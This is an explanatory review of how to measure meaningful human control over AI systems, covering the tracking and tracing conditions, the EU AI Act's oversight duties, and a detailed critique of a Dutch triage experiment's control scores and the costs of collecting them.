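# Criteria for a usable measure of human control over AI: feasibility, sensitivity and coverage

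## What human control over AI means and what a usable measure must do

An AI system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant moral reasons of people and at least one person both understands what it does and answers for it. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that began in 2013 to argue for such control over individual attacks as a requirement of international law. Many states welcomed the idea, partly because it let them avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means in a machine. It has since spread to automated driving, medicine and software that advises on decisions.

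Nobody has settled how to tell whether a given system meets the condition. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO proposed that a practical set of measures must be feasible to collect, sensitive enough to detect differences in control, and broad enough to cover its relevant aspects. They tried out such a set in a simulated pandemic triage task.

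### Why a human presence is not enough

Control becomes a problem when one or more people and one or more AI agents share a task, forming a human-AI team. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital example. An AI tool checks head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the tool's flags, interprets the images and decides, often under time pressure, whether to intervene. Above them, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool for gradual changes in performance. The team can miss a bleed, diagnose it too late, or treat a patient unnecessarily.

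Suppose the radiologist has a few seconds per scan and has learned that the tool is nearly always right. The radiologist then confirms its output by reflex. A human still formally makes every diagnosis, but the hospital would get much the same diagnoses without the radiologist. Roff and Moyes, whom Abbink and colleagues quote, made this point about weapons in 2016. They argued that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantive sense.

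Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several ways in which a person "in the loop" can lack control. The person may influence some parts of the process but not those that matter more morally. For example, a radiologist who can overrule any flag an AI tool raises may have no say in which scans it moves to the front of the queue. The person may also lack information or options, be unable to react properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. Speed and volume make these problems worse because, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a supervisor cannot usefully check a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. Gaube and colleagues worry most about an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without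 giving them the means to do so.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will to explain what the radiologist is missing. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", under which people are responsible for an action when the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They let that process include machines and arrived at two necessary conditions.

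The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the person and the effect. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. This sense of "respond" is modelled on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which considers what would happen if things were different. If a morally relevant fact or reason were different, the system's behaviour would have to differ accordingly, so a good record on the cases that happened to come up is not enough to meet the condition.

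Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted its pictures well, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A haemorrhage tool that had learned to recognise the scanner used for the sickest patients would fail in the same way, though its accuracy figures might look excellent until the hospital bought a new scanner. This makes control hard to measure, because a score built from observed decisions records only what the team did, while tracking also concerns what it would have done in other circumstances.

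The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of the operator, designers, lawmakers or the public authority that writes the traffic rules. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds a distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the action, such as the intention to brake now or to send this draft, while distal reasons are more general and further from it. A system can fully follow proximal reasons and still fail to follow distal ones. For example, an assistant may send exactly the message its user approved and thereby damage the project the message was meant to help.

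The *tracing* condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to be able to understand both its capabilities and possible effects in the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody satisfies the condition, because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. In the hospital, the developer might know that the tool misses small bleeds but regard diagnosis as the doctors' responsibility, while the radiologist signs every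 report believing that the tool misses nothing.

A system can meet both conditions without being good. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war, the attack is under meaningful human control on this account, which is why the commander is culpable. A measure of control therefore differs from a measure of good outcomes, although the two are easy to confuse when the available data are about outcomes.

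### Control before the task

Both conditions can be met without a person watching at the decisive moment. We blame a drunk driver for the earlier decision to drink, even though the driver may be incapable of responsible choice when the crash happens. Control over machines can likewise lie in earlier decisions. Peter Asaro and others, however, hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda has argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures secure it, since commanders may not understand the systems well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

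In some settings, people can exercise control only beforehand. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) lists the reasons. There may be no radio link, because the vehicle is underwater or an enemy is jamming the signal. The mission may require radio silence. Events may move too fast for people to intervene, as in defence against hypersonic missiles, or there may be too many robots to steer.

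The human then needs a correct picture of a situation that has not happened yet. Their example is a drone that photographs a village from low altitude along a route that avoids sacred buildings. The human planner makes the moral decision before take-off, and controls the drone if the village is as they imagined it. If the drone meets a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions, the planner may lose control. This is why predictability matters so much. The Harpy, a munition that circles in search of a particular radar signature and attacks on its own, has a limited flight time, so its user has to foresee only about two hours.

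Counting how often people step in is not enough to measure human control. The count would be zero both for a well-instructed drone and for a radiologist who has stopped paying attention.

### Who needs a measure

Regulators in the European Union will need one soon. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the overseers must be in a position to do:

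- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The article sets no test or threshold for any of these. An inspector can check in a minute whether a stop button exists, but to find out whether a radiologist who reads a hundred flagged scans a day remains aware of automation bias, someone has to measure the radiologist's behaviour.

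These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an EU amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The law presumes that a system conforming to harmonised standards meets the corresponding requirements.

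Armed forces have the same problem but use different terms for it. A US Defense Department directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a United Nations expert group has asked for clarification of the type and degree of human-machine interaction required. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who collect these statements, find it still unclear how to turn them into verifiable design requirements.

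A hospital that introduces the haemorrhage tool has to decide how much time radiologists get per scan and what the senior radiologist audits, and it wants to know whether these arrangements help. Gaube and colleagues would judge them by whether harms become rarer and less severe. That is a sensible goal, but serious harms may be too rare for a hospital to learn much from them in the first months, and errors may fall because the tool has improved, even if oversight has not.

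Finally, designers have to choose a team design, the rule for who decides what in a human-AI team and who checks whom. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, combines questionnaires with behavioural data to compare ways of sharing control between a driver and an automated car. In one of them, the driver gets full authority whenever they turn the wheel with some force. Designers need less from a measure than regulators do, because they need to know only which of several designs gives people more control, whereas a regulator has to decide whether one system gives them enough.

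### The three criteria

Van den Bosch and colleagues state their criteria with this practical use in mind. *Feasibility* means that a measure is easy enough to collect, given the time, expertise, money and disruption to the task involved. *Sensitivity* means that it shows differences in control, particularly between team designs expected to differ. *Coverage* means that the measures together include the relevant aspects of control.

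A measure can fail on feasibility, sensitivity or coverage alone. If the hospital asked a panel of senior radiologists to reconstruct and re-judge every decision in its full context, it might learn a great deal, but it would soon not have enough senior radiologists to do the work, so the measure would not be feasible. If it recorded only whether a doctor signed the report, the answer would be yes under every team design, so the measure would lack sensitivity. If it asked the radiologists only how much in control they felt, it would leave out whether their diagnoses followed the clinical protocol, so the measure would lack coverage.

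The wording of the last criterion changes within the paper. The introduction requires measures to be complementary, meaning that they address different aspects of control, while the conclusion requires the set to cover the relevant aspects. The second requirement is stronger, because two measures can capture entirely different things and still miss a third. The paper describes its own measures as complementary but not complete.

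### Three statistical terms

Sensitivity is the criterion that depends most on statistics, and the triage study reports its results in the usual vocabulary of experimental psychology.

In a *within-subjects* experiment, every participant goes through every condition. Researchers can then compare each person's results across conditions, so personal differences, such as some radiologists being more cautious than others, distort the comparison less than if separate groups tried each design. The experiment also needs fewer participants. But people improve with practice or tire, so researchers randomize the order of the conditions. The triage study randomized the order of its three designs with an AI agent but always began with the condition without one, so practice may account for part of any gain over that first condition.

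A *significance test* gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions did not really differ. The p-value is calculated from an intermediate quantity, which reports label t, F, Z or χ². By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one test in twenty will come out significant by chance when there is no true difference. A result that is not significant does not prove that the conditions are equal. Control may really have been the same, or the measure may not have been sensitive enough, or there may have been too few participants.

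An *effect size* expresses how large a difference is, on a scale that does not depend on the number of participants. For within-subjects data, a common version divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they typically vary from person to person. If radiologists follow the protocol in an average of 5 percentage points more of their cases under design A than under design B, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is d = 5/10 = 0.5. The test statistic is t = d × √n, where n is the number of participants. The same effect size therefore counts as significant with 21 radiologists (t = 2.29, p about 0.03) but not with 10 (t = 1.58, p about 0.15).

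## The triage experiment: how three kinds of control were scored

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran their experiment in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Many people feared that hospitals would soon have to refuse intensive care to patients who needed it, a situation known in the news as "code black". Participants played a physician with more patients than beds, first alone and then with an AI agent in three different roles. The researchers wanted a task that required moral decisions, and they assumed that the heated public debate would help participants take those decisions seriously.

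The debate concerned a real protocol, *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020), from two Dutch doctors' organisations, Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG. It covers how to choose between patients who all need intensive care when doctors can no longer rank them on medical grounds. Patients who will probably need a short stay go first. The next priority is health workers who had frequent, risky contact with patients while protective equipment was scarce, and then younger generations, in bands of twenty years. Any remaining tie is broken at random. Sex, personal relationships and social status must not affect the choice.

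According to *The development of Dutch COVID-19 ICU triage guidelines*, politicians at first disagreed with the age criterion. In November 2020, Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG issued a second version of the guidelines that did not let hospitals make local changes. The Netherlands never had to use it. Participants in the experiment used a simplified version of the protocol.

### Three intentions and three kinds of control

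Van den Bosch and colleagues started from psychology, where control means reaching a goal despite changing circumstances. A person who leads a human-AI team needs power over a partner that can itself change the course of events. The researchers attribute three intentions to such a leader and derive one component of control from each.

The leader wants the team's decisions to respect the values he or she is trying to secure. This aim is the basis for *subjective control*, which is how much control the human reports having had. People may feel out of control if they have no time to examine the agent's advice, or if the agent doesn't do what they thought they had told it to do. They also differ in how much control they generally believe they have over machines, so the control they feel can differ from the control they actually have.

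The leader also wants the team to follow rules set by an outside authority, such as a medical association or a military command. *Normative control* is the power to make the team follow those rules. The researchers assign this responsibility to a human because interpreting guidelines requires judgement, for example about whether a treatment is proportionate to its risks, and because the law can hold a person accountable but not a robot. They call compliance a weak measure of normative control, because a team may follow the rules by coincidence.

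Finally, people want to act morally. *Moral control* is the human's power to make the team act on that human's own moral values, and it matters most when the guidelines don't determine what to do. For example, if the guidelines favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones, they don't settle whether a fit old patient or an unfit young one should get a bed they both need. The physician then has to rely on personal values.

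The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Normative control uses the authority's reasons, and moral control uses the operator's, which can conflict with the authority's. The reasons of designers or of the hospital's management are not separate components. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that control also depends on these people but restrict the study to the person who leads the team during the task.

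An earlier version of the scheme had the same three parts. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) tried out the simulation with health professionals. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, they suggested assessing moral values by asking people afterwards whether they found the team's behaviour ethically appropriate. The February experiment instead recorded each participant's values separately and compared the team's decisions with them. Its score therefore depended on how well a few questions captured those values, rather than on how participants felt about the result.

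### Sixteen patients and nine beds

Eleven women and ten men took part, aged 19 to 47. All had higher education and an affinity with technology. The researchers excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine, to keep the group homogeneous. Participants came in threes and worked on laptops in a quiet room, with a printed copy of the guidelines beside them.

Fictitious patients arrived on screen at an emergency unit at irregular intervals. Each had a card with a computer-generated face, a short history and a coloured dot for mild, average or severe symptoms. The card also gave the patient's fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. The participant sent each patient to intensive care (three beds), the ward (six beds) or home (no limit). Intensive care had too few beds for all the patients with severe symptoms.

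Every round had 16 patients, but the researchers told participants only to expect between 12 and 20, so they could not work out how many beds to hold back. Participants could examine patients in any order. Patients who waited grew sicker and might die before anyone reached them, so deliberating slowly had moral consequences of its own. Each decision also used up capacity, so two participants with the same patients could soon face different choices.

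Participants had instructions to look beyond the individual patient and do good for as many people as possible. They had to follow the guidelines as closely as they could and decide for themselves only where the guidelines gave too little support. Personal values therefore had a legitimate role in only some decisions, which matters for the moral score.

A simple model of each patient's health calculated who survived the first simulated day and in what condition. The researchers report these figures as team performance, separately from the three control scores. They do not claim that the model is medically valid; they used it to give participants plausible feedback and to produce uniform outcome figures. The code for the triage task is publicly available from MATRX Software, the package on which the simulation runs.

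### Who decided in each condition

Each participant first worked alone as a baseline, then worked with an agent under the three designs in random order, watching a short tutorial video before each one.

In the *advice design* (TDP-1 in the paper), the agent showed statistics about other patients and recommended a destination, and the human made every decision. In the version van der Waa and colleagues describe, ten lay people had judged the same patients with no limit on beds, and the agent recommended the destination they had chosen most often among those that still had a free bed. In February, the researchers warned participants that the agent was working from preliminary data and might be wrong.

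The *divided design* (TDP-2) split the patients between human and agent, on the idea that an agent may be able to recognise a moral dilemma without being able to resolve it. If the agent could not give a patient the care it preferred because the beds were full, it alerted the human, who could take the patient over. If several of its patients had nearly equal scores, it passed them to the human.

In the *autonomous design* (TDP-3), the agent decided about all 16 patients using instructions that participants had given it beforehand. The human can watch and ask for explanations but cannot stop a decision. Van der Waa and colleagues intended the design for repeated use, so that people could see how the agent applied their instructions and correct them before the next round. The February experiment collected the instructions only once, so participants had no chance to correct them.

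The researchers composed four series of 16 patients and used each series in only one condition, which makes the conditions harder to compare. They made the series similar, but if one happened to contain easier cases, scores in its condition would be better regardless of the team design. Randomizing the order of the conditions does not remove this problem, but rotating the series among the conditions would have.

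### How the agent used a participant's values

After the baseline round, participants answered questions about four social factors: age, gender, marital status and profession. For each factor, they first said whether it should count when intensive-care beds are scarce. If they said yes, they chose which of two groups should be more eligible. The questions compared people under 60 with people over 60, men with women, married people who had children at home with people who did not, and healthcare workers with everyone else.

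A participant thus gave at most eight answers. The software immediately turned them into a personal agent for the divided and autonomous designs. In the autonomous design, the participant influenced the team only through these answers.

The agent added a patient's severity to a priority score:

triage score = severity + (age + profession + fitness + gender + marital status) / 5

Severity is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Each of the five terms in the brackets lies between −1 and +1. Fitness rises in steps of one half from −1 (very low) to +1 (very high). If the participant has a preference about gender, marital status or profession, patients who match it get +1 and others get −1. The age score changes by one half between each of five age bands, rising with age if the participant favours older patients and falling if they favour younger ones. Patients with a total of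 3 or more go to intensive care, those with at least 2 but less than 3 go to the ward, and the rest are treated at home. If no bed of the right kind is free, the patient moves down one level of care.

In an example from Van den Bosch and colleagues, one participant gives priority to older patients, women, married people and care workers. Two patients arrive, both with moderate symptoms and low fitness.

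| | Librarian, 28, single man | Nurse, 62, married woman |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Marital status | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of the five terms | −4 | +3 |
| Sum divided by 5 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Triage score | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Destination | home | ward |

The two patients are equally ill and equally unfit, so the participant's views on the four social factors decide who gets the hospital bed.

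The same rule gives a different result for a participant who answered "no" to all four factors. Gender and marital status then don't affect the score, and the agent takes its scores for age and profession from the guidelines, which favour young people and health workers infected on duty. The librarian gets +0.5 for age and −0.5 for fitness, which bring his total to exactly 2, so he goes to the ward. The nurse also reaches 2 if she caught the virus at work, but if she caught it elsewhere, she scores 1.8 and goes home.

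Under this default, someone who says that age should play no role still gets an agent that favours the young. The agent then follows the authority's norm instead of that person's conviction, although the autonomous design is supposed to carry out the human's moral instructions.

The thresholds also make the rule crude, because in nearly every case only the sign of the priority score matters. A severely ill patient qualifies for intensive care if the score is zero or higher and goes to the ward if it is even slightly negative. Moderately ill patients go to the ward or home on the same basis. Mildly ill patients go home unless all five terms are at their maximum. A participant's strong and weak objections to a patient therefore almost always have the same effect.

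The official protocol considers its criteria one after another, so a later one matters only if the earlier ones leave a tie, whereas the agent adds them all up and lets a preferred gender make up for an unfavoured age. The protocol also allows non-medical criteria only for access to intensive care, not to hospital in general, but the agent in the example uses them to deny the librarian an ordinary ward bed. Real triage would not leave the choice to one person either, because the non-medical steps require a team of several professionals, including at least one intensive-care specialist (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023, *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*).

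### Scoring subjective control

After each of the four rounds, participants rated on a five-point scale how well these statements applied to them:

- they had difficulty keeping track of the patients and the available resources
- they felt time pressure
- for most patients, they had made a decision that was appropriate at the time
- their decisions had led to a good distribution of care among all patients.

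Agreement with the statements about difficulty and time pressure indicates less control, so those ratings have to be reversed before anyone combines the four.

None of the statements mentions the agent, so the researchers could use the same questionnaire in the baseline, which had no agent. But this also meant that participants never rated their control over the agent directly. In the autonomous design, it is unclear what "my decisions" refers to, since the participant made none during the round.

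Van der Waa and colleagues had used eight statements about control. The February experiment kept four of them for subjective control and moved the other four, including one about feeling responsible for the patients' well-being, to a separate scale for *moral load*, the effort of weighing moral considerations. A participant who felt in control of the task but not responsible for the patients could therefore still score high on subjective control.

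For the other part of the subjective measure, the software picked four of the 16 patients at random, showed the participant the decision for each, and asked how content they were with it. Psychologists call this stimulated recall, because a concrete reminder prompts people to recall what they experienced. The researchers limited it to four patients to save time. With so few, a single regretted decision makes up a quarter of the participant's answers, and a random draw may miss the hardest dilemma of the round.

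### Scoring normative control

The researchers scored each decision for compliance against the judgement of one medical expert, who had worked as an ambulance nurse for more than 20 years. The expert read the same guidelines as the participants, then marked each of the three destinations as compliant or not for each of the 64 patient cards. For a given patient, intensive care might comply while the ward and home treatment did not.

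The score is the share of compliant decisions in a round. If 10 of the 16 decisions match a destination the expert approved, normative control is 10/16, or 0.625. The agent's decisions count the same as the human's. In the autonomous design, the score therefore describes only what the agent did with its instructions.

The expert knew that beds were scarce but judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If three severely ill patients already fill intensive care and a fourth arrives for whom the expert approved only intensive care, the participant has to choose between the ward and home, and either choice counts as a violation. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, and the best score a team can get depends partly on its earlier decisions. A low score could mean either that the human failed to make the team follow the rules or that the beds the expert approved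 were already taken.

### Scoring moral control

For the moral score, the researchers compared each decision with the participant's answers about the four social factors. A decision scores +1 if it is consistent with those values, −1 if it is inconsistent, and 0 if it is unrelated to them. In their example, a participant gives priority to married patients, so assigning a married patient to intensive care scores +1, to the ward 0, and to home treatment −1. The team's moral control in a round is the average over its 16 decisions. For example, six consistent decisions, five inconsistent ones and five zeros would give (6 − 5)/16, or about 0.06.

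The example involves only one factor, but a real participant may care about several. If someone favours both women and married people, those preferences conflict when the person being considered is an unmarried woman. The paper gives no rule for combining them into one score of +1, 0 or −1.

A more serious problem is that the score doesn't account for how ill the patient is. Sending a married patient with mild symptoms home, as good triage would normally require, counts as a breach of the participant's values. But the participant was asked who should have priority when beds are scarce, and never said that married people should get intensive care whether or not they need it. The instructions also told participants to apply their personal values only in cases that the guidelines left open, but the average includes all 16 patients. A participant who followed the instructions exactly could easily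 score near zero.

In the baseline condition, participants gave their answers after they had finished the round, so they may have adjusted their stated values to match what they had just done. In the other three conditions, the answers came before the decisions.

### The same answers on both sides

The researchers scored the team against the elicited values in all four conditions. In the divided and autonomous designs, those values also helped determine what the agent did, so the agent in effect already had the standard used to score its team.

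Even so, the autonomous design can get a low moral score, because the agent takes severity and fitness into account and the score leaves them out. The nurse from the earlier example has every social characteristic that the participant prefers, but the agent sends her to the ward, which scores 0 under the rule for married patients. If her symptoms were mild, her triage score would be 1.6 and the agent would send her home, which would score −1. In both cases the agent has applied the participant's values exactly as programmed, so a low score could simply reflect the mismatch between the two formulas.

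A high score would also be hard to interpret, because it might show only that the software carried out its settings, which is little evidence that the human could have changed the team's course. The score also couldn't reveal a mistake in the settings. If a participant misread the question about age and chose "less" instead of "more", the agent would favour the wrong patients and get a higher score for doing so.

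Military researchers in Britain have used a design that avoids part of this problem. In the trials described in UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, they set AI systems either to match a participant's preferences or to deliberately diverge from them, and asked participants whether they would delegate triage to the system. If the pandemic task had included an agent that followed somebody else's values, Van den Bosch and colleagues could have observed whether participants noticed the difference and, in the divided design, whether they took patients back from the agent.

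## Feasibility: what it costs to collect each measure

The three triage scores took very different amounts of work. For subjective control, participants answered a few questions after each round. For moral control, they answered at most eight questions once, and software did the rest. Normative control took three hours of an experienced ambulance nurse's time. Van den Bosch and colleagues treat feasibility as a single property, but its costs fall on different people, and a method that saves one person's time may use up another's. They are easier to compare in five parts:

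- *participants' time*, including training and any questions after the task
- *experts' time*, whether the experts judge decisions, write questions or conduct interviews
- *a reference standard*, the judgement or rule against which someone scores a decision as right or wrong
- *disturbance of the task*, meaning any change in how people work because someone is measuring them
- *adaptation*, the work of fitting the measure to a new domain.

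The effort of establishing a reference standard is easy to overlook. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from an EU-funded aviation project for people who are not experts in human factors, lists the expertise, time and material that each measure requires. Accuracy, the share of events that a person identifies correctly, gets the lowest rating for expertise and time and requires no material. But someone first has to establish which answers are correct, as the nurse did in the triage task.

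### Questionnaires and remembered states

Each participant gave eight ratings of subjective control per round, or 32 over the whole experiment. In each round, four ratings were for the general statements and four were for decisions that the software showed again on screen. Showing all 16 patients again each round would have raised the total to 80. The method needs no expert or reference standard, and it doesn't interfere with the task because participants answer after the round.

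*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews of ways to measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. It found the same advantages for self-ratings, which were cheap and easy to administer and analyse, and did not interfere with the task.

The drawback is that people rate their state from memory. A participant who felt overwhelmed by the fourth patient has to recall that feeling after the sixteenth, and Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that people struggle to recall the values and emotions they had in the moment. The researchers would prefer to measure control while people exercise it, but asking questions during the task would interfere with it.

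Drivers pose the same problem. *Measuring Driver Perception* examined what drivers noticed while turning left at urban intersections. Asking questions during the turn would have been dangerous, so drivers had to answer from memory after they had crossed the intersection and parked.

A shorter interval helps. SafeTeam includes a single question for use after each joint action, "Who produced the outcome of the joint action?", with answers from 1 (definitely the artificial partner) to 9 (definitely me). Unlike the triage statements, it asks about the agent directly. But asking it after every patient would add 64 ratings per participant and interrupt a round in which patients get sicker while they wait. SafeTeam also warns that the question doesn't suit monitoring tasks, so it would be little use in the autonomous design, where the human only watches.

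Adapting a questionnaire to another task requires rewriting questions, not just replacing a few nouns. For example, the triage statement about keeping track of patients and resources would mean little to a radiologist who reads one scan at a time. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that a driving task would need its own questions, and that their own wording turned out to be ambiguous.

### Quick questions about values

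The value questions were even quicker, since each participant gave only four to eight answers in the whole experiment. This method needs no expert either, because participants supply the reference standard themselves.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found no relation between participants' stated values and the triage decisions. They considered that participants may have had no moral views on things like marital status, or that the patient cards may have been too abstract to arouse any feeling. They thought it more likely that direct questions do not make people reflect deeply enough.

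One suggestion is to explore people's moral beliefs in a dialogue, or to present situations in which their decisions reveal their preferences. Film clips or actors could replace the patient cards. All of these options take more effort. A 20-minute conversation with each of the 21 participants would take seven hours of an interviewer's time, and someone would still have to convert the answers into numbers for the scoring rule. It is uncertain whether the extra effort would be worthwhile, because the experiment tried only one way of eliciting values. Better answers also wouldn't fix a scoring rule that ignores how ill the patient is.

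### Judging decisions in context

The nurse took three hours, including three short breaks, to judge the 64 patient cards and explain the verdicts, or about 2.8 minutes per card. Software can apply the resulting table of compliant destinations to any number of participants, so a hundred participants would have taken no more of the nurse's time than 21 did.

The table takes little work to produce because it leaves out the circumstances, such as the number of free beds. It also makes no allowance for participants who planned ahead. Under the guidelines, a severely ill but fairly fit patient goes to intensive care. A participant who expects worse cases later might put that patient on the ward to save the bed, and the table would count this as a violation. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants broke the rules for individual patients in this way to follow them better overall,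 though they concede that their design cannot confirm it.

To judge in context, an expert would have to see each decision together with the free beds and the waiting patients at that moment. With 21 participants and 64 decisions each, that means

21 × 64 = 1,344 judgements.

At the nurse's pace of 64 in three hours, the work would take

1,344 / 64 × 3 = 63 hours,

or about eight working days. A second expert, needed to check whether experts agree, would bring the total to 126 hours.

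The true pace might be faster, because an expert would judge only the destination the participant chose instead of all three, and would soon know the cards by heart. It might also be slower, because the expert would have to take in a new hospital situation every time. The bigger difference is that judging in context takes about three hours for every participant, while the table takes three hours once.

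Two compromises would take less expert time. The second expert could re-judge a random fifth of the decisions, which would take less than 13 hours and still give an estimate of how well the two experts agree. Alternatively, one expert could judge every card in four situations, with intensive care full or not and the ward full or not. These 256 judgements would take about 12 hours and again produce a table that works for any number of participants. The measure would no longer count violations the participant could not avoid, but it would still penalise someone who saves a bed for later.

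A second opinion on the original table would have taken only three more hours. Van den Bosch and colleagues say they consulted a single expert for logistical reasons and accept that consulting several would probably have improved the scoring.

In a working hospital, an expert cannot fill in such a table beforehand, because nobody knows who next month's patients will be. If a radiologist reads a hundred flagged scans a day, an expert working at the nurse's pace would need 4.7 hours to review each day's decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues consider this judgement hard or impossible to automate, since compliance depends on circumstances the guidelines do not specify. Current language models could probably propose verdicts, but an expert would still have to check a sample of those verdicts.

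### Thinking aloud and interviews

Van der Waa and colleagues ran a slower study with the same simulation. In November 2020 they invited seven health professionals. Four had triage experience as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each came alone for about two hours, did one round without the agent, and then worked with the advice, divided and autonomous designs, in that order. While working with the agent, they thought aloud, and the experimenter prompted them when necessary to explain their actions. They also filled in questionnaires, which served mainly to suggest interview questions.

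The seven sessions took about 14 hours of the professionals' time and 14 of the experimenter's, not including time spent analysing the recordings. Testing 21 participants this way would have taken about 42 hours of each. The February experiment tested its 21 participants three at a time, so it needed only seven sessions.

The interviews showed that, in the advice design, many of the professionals changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them because they took its advice to represent what doctors in general would decide. "All those other doctors probably know best," one argued. The advice actually came from ten lay people. A questionnaire would have missed this misunderstanding and recorded only that these professionals felt adequately in control, as they said they did.

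In the divided design, most participants struggled to keep an overview because the agent could fill beds they were counting on. They valued being able to overrule how it divided the patients. In the autonomous design, no participants felt their answers to the value questions gave them control, even though some could see the agent was following those answers. They also felt less responsible for the patients than in the other designs.

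Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel in control when they quickly notice the consequences of their actions, and feel less control and responsibility when the consequences emerge much later. Their evidence fits this conclusion, since taking a patient back from the agent has an immediate effect and answering value questions has a delayed one. But participants could also have felt less control in the autonomous design because everyone used it last, it moved too fast for them to follow, or it gave them no way to intervene.

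Thinking aloud may disturb the task, because it takes time that participants already lack. Two of the seven participants found that patients arrived too fast, and the group made little use of the agent's explanations because they didn't have time. One commented, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Van der Waa and colleagues report no comparison between rounds with and without thinking aloud.

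Interviews are fairly easy to adapt to a new domain, because the interviewer can rephrase a question that someone misunderstands. But the interviewer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a surprising answer.

### Freezing the task

Researchers can also stop a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask what the person knows at that moment. A triage participant might have to say how many intensive-care beds are free, or where the agent will send the next patient. These *freeze probes* measure situation awareness. A person needs this awareness to exercise control, but can have it without any power to act. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

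Freezing a scenario to ask participants questions demands a lot of them. Moens and colleagues recommend three to five practice runs, followed by scenarios with at least two or three freezes each. The freezes should come at random moments, three to six minutes apart, and each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. With three freezes in each of the four triage rounds, each participant would have faced 120 to 180 questions and up to 24 minutes of interruption.

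Researchers often depart from this protocol. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each, at points fixed in advance, so the interruptions could add up to half an hour. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a study of intensive-care teams, used fewer questions, 13 in one case and 26 over two freezes in another.

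Experts must write the questions, after analysing the goals of the task and what people need to know to reach them. Existing questions need work too. For a trial on the resuscitation of children, described in *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool on caregivers' team situational awareness*, a panel of senior emergency physicians, nurses and a statistician adapted an earlier set of questions.

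Freezing a task to ask people questions does not seem to harm their performance. According to Moens and colleagues, 11 studies examined whether SAGAT, which uses these freezes, affected performance or workload, and none found a negative effect. Asking questions while the task continues had negative effects in 6 of 15 studies.

Other reviewers still call freezing intrusive. Moens and colleagues think this is largely because reviewers mean different things by "intrusive". Some look at performance and workload, while others ask whether the questions change what people are aware of, or whether the freezes disrupt safety-critical work. A question about free beds may remind a participant to keep counting them, so later answers would come from someone the question has made more attentive. The 11 studies do not rule this out. Some participants also complain about the interruptions, which could make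 hospital staff reluctant to take part.

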